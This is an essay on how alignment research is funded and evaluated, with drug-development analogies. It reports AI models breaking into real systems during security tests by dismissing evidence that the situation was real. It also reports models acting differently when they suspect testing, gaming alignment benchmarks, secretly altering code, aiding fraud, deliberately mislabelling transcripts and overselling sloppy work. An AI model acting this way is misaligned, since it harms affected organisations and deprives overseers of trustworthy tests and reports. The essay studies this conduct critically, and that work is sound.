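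Selection of this kind can reshape a field even if nobody prefers easy problems. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. In each funding round, 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second get results, and funders renew only those people's grants. After two rounds, 4 people remain on hard problems and 64 on easy ones, so the share working on hard problems has fallen from 50 percent to about 6 percent. It doesn't follow that the hard problems were more important, and Wentworth accepts that the easy ones could in principle be the right ones to work on.

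He also thinks that newcomers see the hard part of a problem, don't know how to start, and switch to something easier. He blames recruitment through university clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He would rather recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

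Many people disagreed with Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*. A later reviewer wrote that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensibly putting tractable problems first, and that he was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. One commenter objected that theoretical worst cases don't rule out Bob's work on debate, and that people often give up on an approach at the first apparent obstacle. Another pointed out that abstract theory lacks reliable feedback, so theorists may produce elegant mathematics of no practical use.

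A better reply comes from the history of AI. For years, critics said that neural networks only imitated the surface of language. Many academics also disliked simply making models larger because it wasn't novel, but scaling turned out to be central to progress. The commenter who made this point thought that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, might be in a similar position now. Wentworth agreed that it could plausibly be on track to solve the core problems, but only if the field had about ten times as long as it appears to have. The example should make funders less confident in anyone's judgment about which work addresses the "real" problem, including Wentworth's. It also supports part of his complaint, since the most popular research was not the research that mattered most.

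The dispute continued when Braun (2026) wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and funding still discourage ambitious work, and praised people who had taken risks on it. A forum member called Buck replied that interpretability work had probably been bad for the field, because the people doing it could have done something else. When experienced people disagree this much about one of the field's largest areas, a committee can't settle it by averaging their scores.

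Drug companies sometimes protect novel projects with a separate budget, and an alignment funder could do the same for hard problems. It would still have to choose whom to fund. Another commenter on Wentworth's post noted that funders will struggle to tell good work from bad if good work produces no visible results for years.

### How funders and laboratories divide their effort

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the funding projected for 2026 in the funder bulletin, so its choices affect alignment research more than any single drug company's choices affect drug research. Most of its AI teams specialise by theme and hedge across different dates for the arrival of transformative AI, while one team plans for transformative AI within the next few years. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, the technical team assesses possible projects by their importance, neglectedness and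 tractability, and interviews outside experts.

Its staff also try to create better options, as SmithKline Beecham's teams did. The grantmaker who called the strategy underdeveloped spends most of their time seeking better proposals, for example by pitching ideas to promising researchers. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the funder closed an open call for proposals so that staff could look for people to fill critical gaps. Such searches take much more staff time per dollar, and the funder already names staff time as its main limit. It has also made approval faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator, and a $10m grant for an institute to involve leading mathematicians in AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation.

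The UK AI Security Institute's fund is closer to a formal portfolio review. Its staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. The winners come from fields as different as economics and cognitive science. OpenAI supported the fund partly because it wanted outside work that is "uncorrelated" with its own, in case the main methods stop working as models grow. Scannell gives a similar reason for wanting disease models whose errors are unrelated.

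Laboratories say less about how they weigh one line of work against another. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Google DeepMind's safety teams, whose subjects include human oversight of AI, interpretability, automated alignment research, risk assessment, and safeguards against misuse and loss of control. The list shows which problems the company takes seriously, but not how much staff or computing power each one gets. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's tools and gives a deliberately incomplete list of suggested topics.

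The largest single bet is Coefficient Giving's $160m grant to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK institute. Resolution plans to use mathematical theory to decide which directions of automated research are worth pursuing, which makes the theory a decision tool in Scannell and Bosley's sense. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108m is guaranteed and the other $52m depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. These conditions concern how much Resolution can usefully spend, whereas a drug company releases the money for Phase III when the drug has done well in patients. Tying the $52m to results would have required both sides to agree on a test of whether the research was working.

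## Evidence on alignment research itself

A funder can pay alignment researchers by results only if some test shows whether their work has made models safer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has documented in detail how its own tests fell short. Before releasing a model, its staff audit it for misalignment, a tendency to act against its developers' intentions. In the terms of the predictive validity model, the audit is a decision tool meant to predict how the AI model will behave in real use. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems, and concedes that its audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

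### What the audits missed

All four incidents happened during security exercises. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were not in one, and had pursued the exercises recklessly. It found no sign that they had other goals or tried to hide what they did.

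Earlier audits had found milder faults of the same kind. One Claude model had justified price-fixing in a simulated business after calling it unethical. The audits therefore identified the right kind of fault but gave little indication of how much harm it could cause.

Part of the difficulty is that the behaviour was rare in ordinary testing but common in particular circumstances. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three of the incidents, made up of six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six. Yet when Anthropic rebuilt the circumstances as a test, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave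 mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

The UK AI Security Institute got another figure for the same model in its own security test, which deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate in that set-up could be from about 11 to 35 percent. A single "misalignment score" for Mythos 5 would have to average over situations like these, and would depend mostly on which situations the testers had thought of.

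### When a model suspects a test

Models may also behave differently when they think they are in a test. The rate of misbehaviour that auditors observe is then

observed rate = a × t + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the share of tests that the model recognizes as tests, t is how often it misbehaves in those, and r is how often it misbehaves when it believes the situation is real. Suppose r is 2 percent and a is 90 percent. A model that behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test will misbehave in 0.2 percent of all tests. A model that is more careless when it suspects a test, because it thinks nobody can get hurt, might have a t of 10 percent and misbehave in 9.2 percent of all tests. The two are equally dangerous in real use. Auditors could correct for the difference if they knew a and t, but to measure those they would have to know when the model believes it is being tested.

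Anthropic ran into this problem with its reconstructions. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully about 30 percent of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so they might behave better in a real system, but the statement can also be an excuse. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the original incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The fall from 80 to 30 percent is encouraging either way, but nobody knows what rate of harmful behavior in real systems either figure corresponds to.

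METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had raised the issue in March, before the incidents came to light, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since a model that recognises tests could weaken the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that test recognition is more common than the company believes.

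Training can weaken a test as well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. Drug companies never had this problem, because a drug can't adapt to what its trial measures. Cotra adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

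### How much a clean audit is worth

The *Risk Report* argues that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with training processes that staff designed adversarially, on how Anthropic trained its current models, and on the alignment assessment itself. How much the assessment adds depends on the share of misaligned models it would catch. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 10 percent before the assessment, and the assessment never raises a false alarm.

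| Share of misaligned models the audit would catch | Chance of misalignment after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

Nobody knows which row applies. An auditor can plant a fault in a model and check whether colleagues find it, but a fault that arises by accident may be harder to find.

On METR's behalf, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They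 described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing.

This result complicates efforts to measure the productivity of alignment research. If models are safe because they can't yet do much damage, their good record is little evidence that alignment methods work, and it will become less reassuring as the models become more capable.

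### Test scores and ordinary use

Other teams stage situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Such case studies can prove that a model will do something at least once, but they can't show how often it would happen at a real company, because the researchers chose scenarios likely to reveal misbehaviour.

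Evidence from everyday work has the opposite weakness. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that do sloppy work and oversell it. This behaviour occurred in real use, but the observations come largely from one researcher, who often gives the AIs very difficult tasks that are hard to check and expects this to make the problems more common and more visible. To learn whether staged tests predict this behaviour, someone would have to score several models on the tests and on everyday work, then compare the rankings.

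Even a safety score that correlates with good behaviour could mislead funders. In 2024 Ren and colleagues introduced the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety, which is possible because many safety benchmarks track general capability. Suppose a safety score correlates with capability at 0.8, good behaviour in use correlates with capability at 0.6, and the score and the behaviour are otherwise unrelated. They will still correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which would be respectable for a disease model. But the score would not predict which of several equally capable AI models behaves better, so a funder who paid for higher scores would be paying for capability.

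Anthropic's investigation suggests that a narrower test may do better. Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on tests of the specific faults that investigators had seen in the incidents, such as biased reasoning. The company then found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test held out from that training. This is a proper alignment experiment, with a treatment and a measured result. However, Anthropic chose what to measure after the incidents, so the agreement between the tests and the incidents was not a prediction.

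### Can AI models judge alignment research?

AI systems can already carry out some alignment research cheaply. The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* tried hundreds of corrections, but only for faults that people had already described. Without such guidance, a system would also have to decide which projects were worth doing.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured that ability for experimental safety research. They asked experienced researchers which of two proposals they preferred, had them discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, and kept only the answers given with strong confidence. On the resulting 92 pairs, they estimate that researchers agree with each other 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. With only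 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be from about 50 to 70 percent.

These percentages can be converted into correlations like those used for drug tests. If scores follow normal distributions, a rate of agreement p on pairs corresponds to

ρ = sin(π × (p − ½))

which gives 0.75 for the researchers and 0.31 for Fable 5. Both are probably too high for proposals in general, because the confidence filter favours clear cases. Still, the gap between them shows how little volume can do for a weak judge. A researcher who picks the best of ten proposals gets one that is about 1.15 standard deviations better than average by the group's standards. Fable 5 would have to choose from about 6,000 proposals to do as well.

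All of this measures agreement with researchers, whose own judgement may be poor. Alignment researchers disagree sharply about which problems matter, and TASTE does not record which proposals produced useful results when someone carried them out. If the researchers' preferences correlated at 0.5 with eventual success, and the model had no information that they lacked, its choices would correlate with success at only about 0.15. But a model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose points on TASTE, because the benchmark counts every disagreement with them as a mistake.

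TASTE also has a model compare two plans before anyone has seen any results. In practice a model could learn from each experiment before choosing the next, as the chemists who developed H2 blockers did, so it might choose better than its score on TASTE implies.

METR has also found that AI models show weak judgement in AI research more generally. In its June evaluation of Mythos 5, METR (2026) saw the model choose poorly which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. In November METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If alignment research lacks valid tests, it needs people or machines that can invent them, and the November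 task tested that ability directly. The judges were again human experts, though, and nobody knows how well their opinion of a new evaluation predicts its usefulness.

### Does cheaper research speed up progress?

AI models are improving very fast on tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. This length doubles about every 3.6 months for largely software tasks, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

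Faster work on tasks has apparently led to faster progress in AI capabilities, though it need not, as drug companies found with mass screening. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's October assessment of Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. It saw no strong diminishing returns.

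Like the drug companies' before-and-after reports, the design lacks a comparison group, because no similar company worked without AI. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

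Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the path from better AI to faster progress into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort if computing power doesn't run short, and the effort produces better AI. He thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour useless, though a shortage could still appear later. He also attributes some of the acceleration to AI progress becoming easier, which would have helped human researchers too.

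This is the best evidence against assuming that every field will repeat Eroom's law, but it comes from capabilities research, where a team can run a new model on benchmarks and quickly see whether it has improved. AI has so far helped drug developers more with chemistry than with choosing targets. In alignment research, it may similarly help more with running experiments than with deciding what to test and whether to believe the result. Suppose a project spends half its time on each, and AI makes the experiments ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half. The project then takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.8. Making the experiments a hundred times as fast would raise that only to 2.0.

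### Measuring the missing correlations

For most tools people use to judge alignment work, no one is known to have measured how well the results match the outcome that matters.

| Decision tool | Outcome it stands for | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's audits before release | Harmful behaviour in real use | None known |
| Reconstructed incidents | The same behaviour in real systems | None known |
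| Staged scenarios of Lynch and colleagues | Sabotage or fraud by working agents | None known |
| Fable 5's choices in TASTE | Researchers' preferences | About 0.31, converted from 60% agreement |
| Researchers' preferences in TASTE | Success of the research | None known |

| METR's task lengths | Speed of real AI research | None known, though both have risen |

Measuring these correlations would take many AI models, just as checking a disease model takes many compounds. If researchers scored ten AI models on a test and found a correlation of 0.5 with behaviour in use, the true correlation could be from about −0.2 to 0.86. With 50 models, the range would narrow to between about 0.26 and 0.68. Models from one developer share much of their training, so 50 of them would count as fewer than 50 independent cases.

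Unlike drug companies, developers have a written record of nearly everything their product does. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal work. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. A similar search of ordinary use, with suitable protection for users' privacy, could supply the outcomes to compare with each model's test scores. People would have to check a sample of the reviews, since Lynch and colleagues found that models sometimes mislabel transcripts on purpose.
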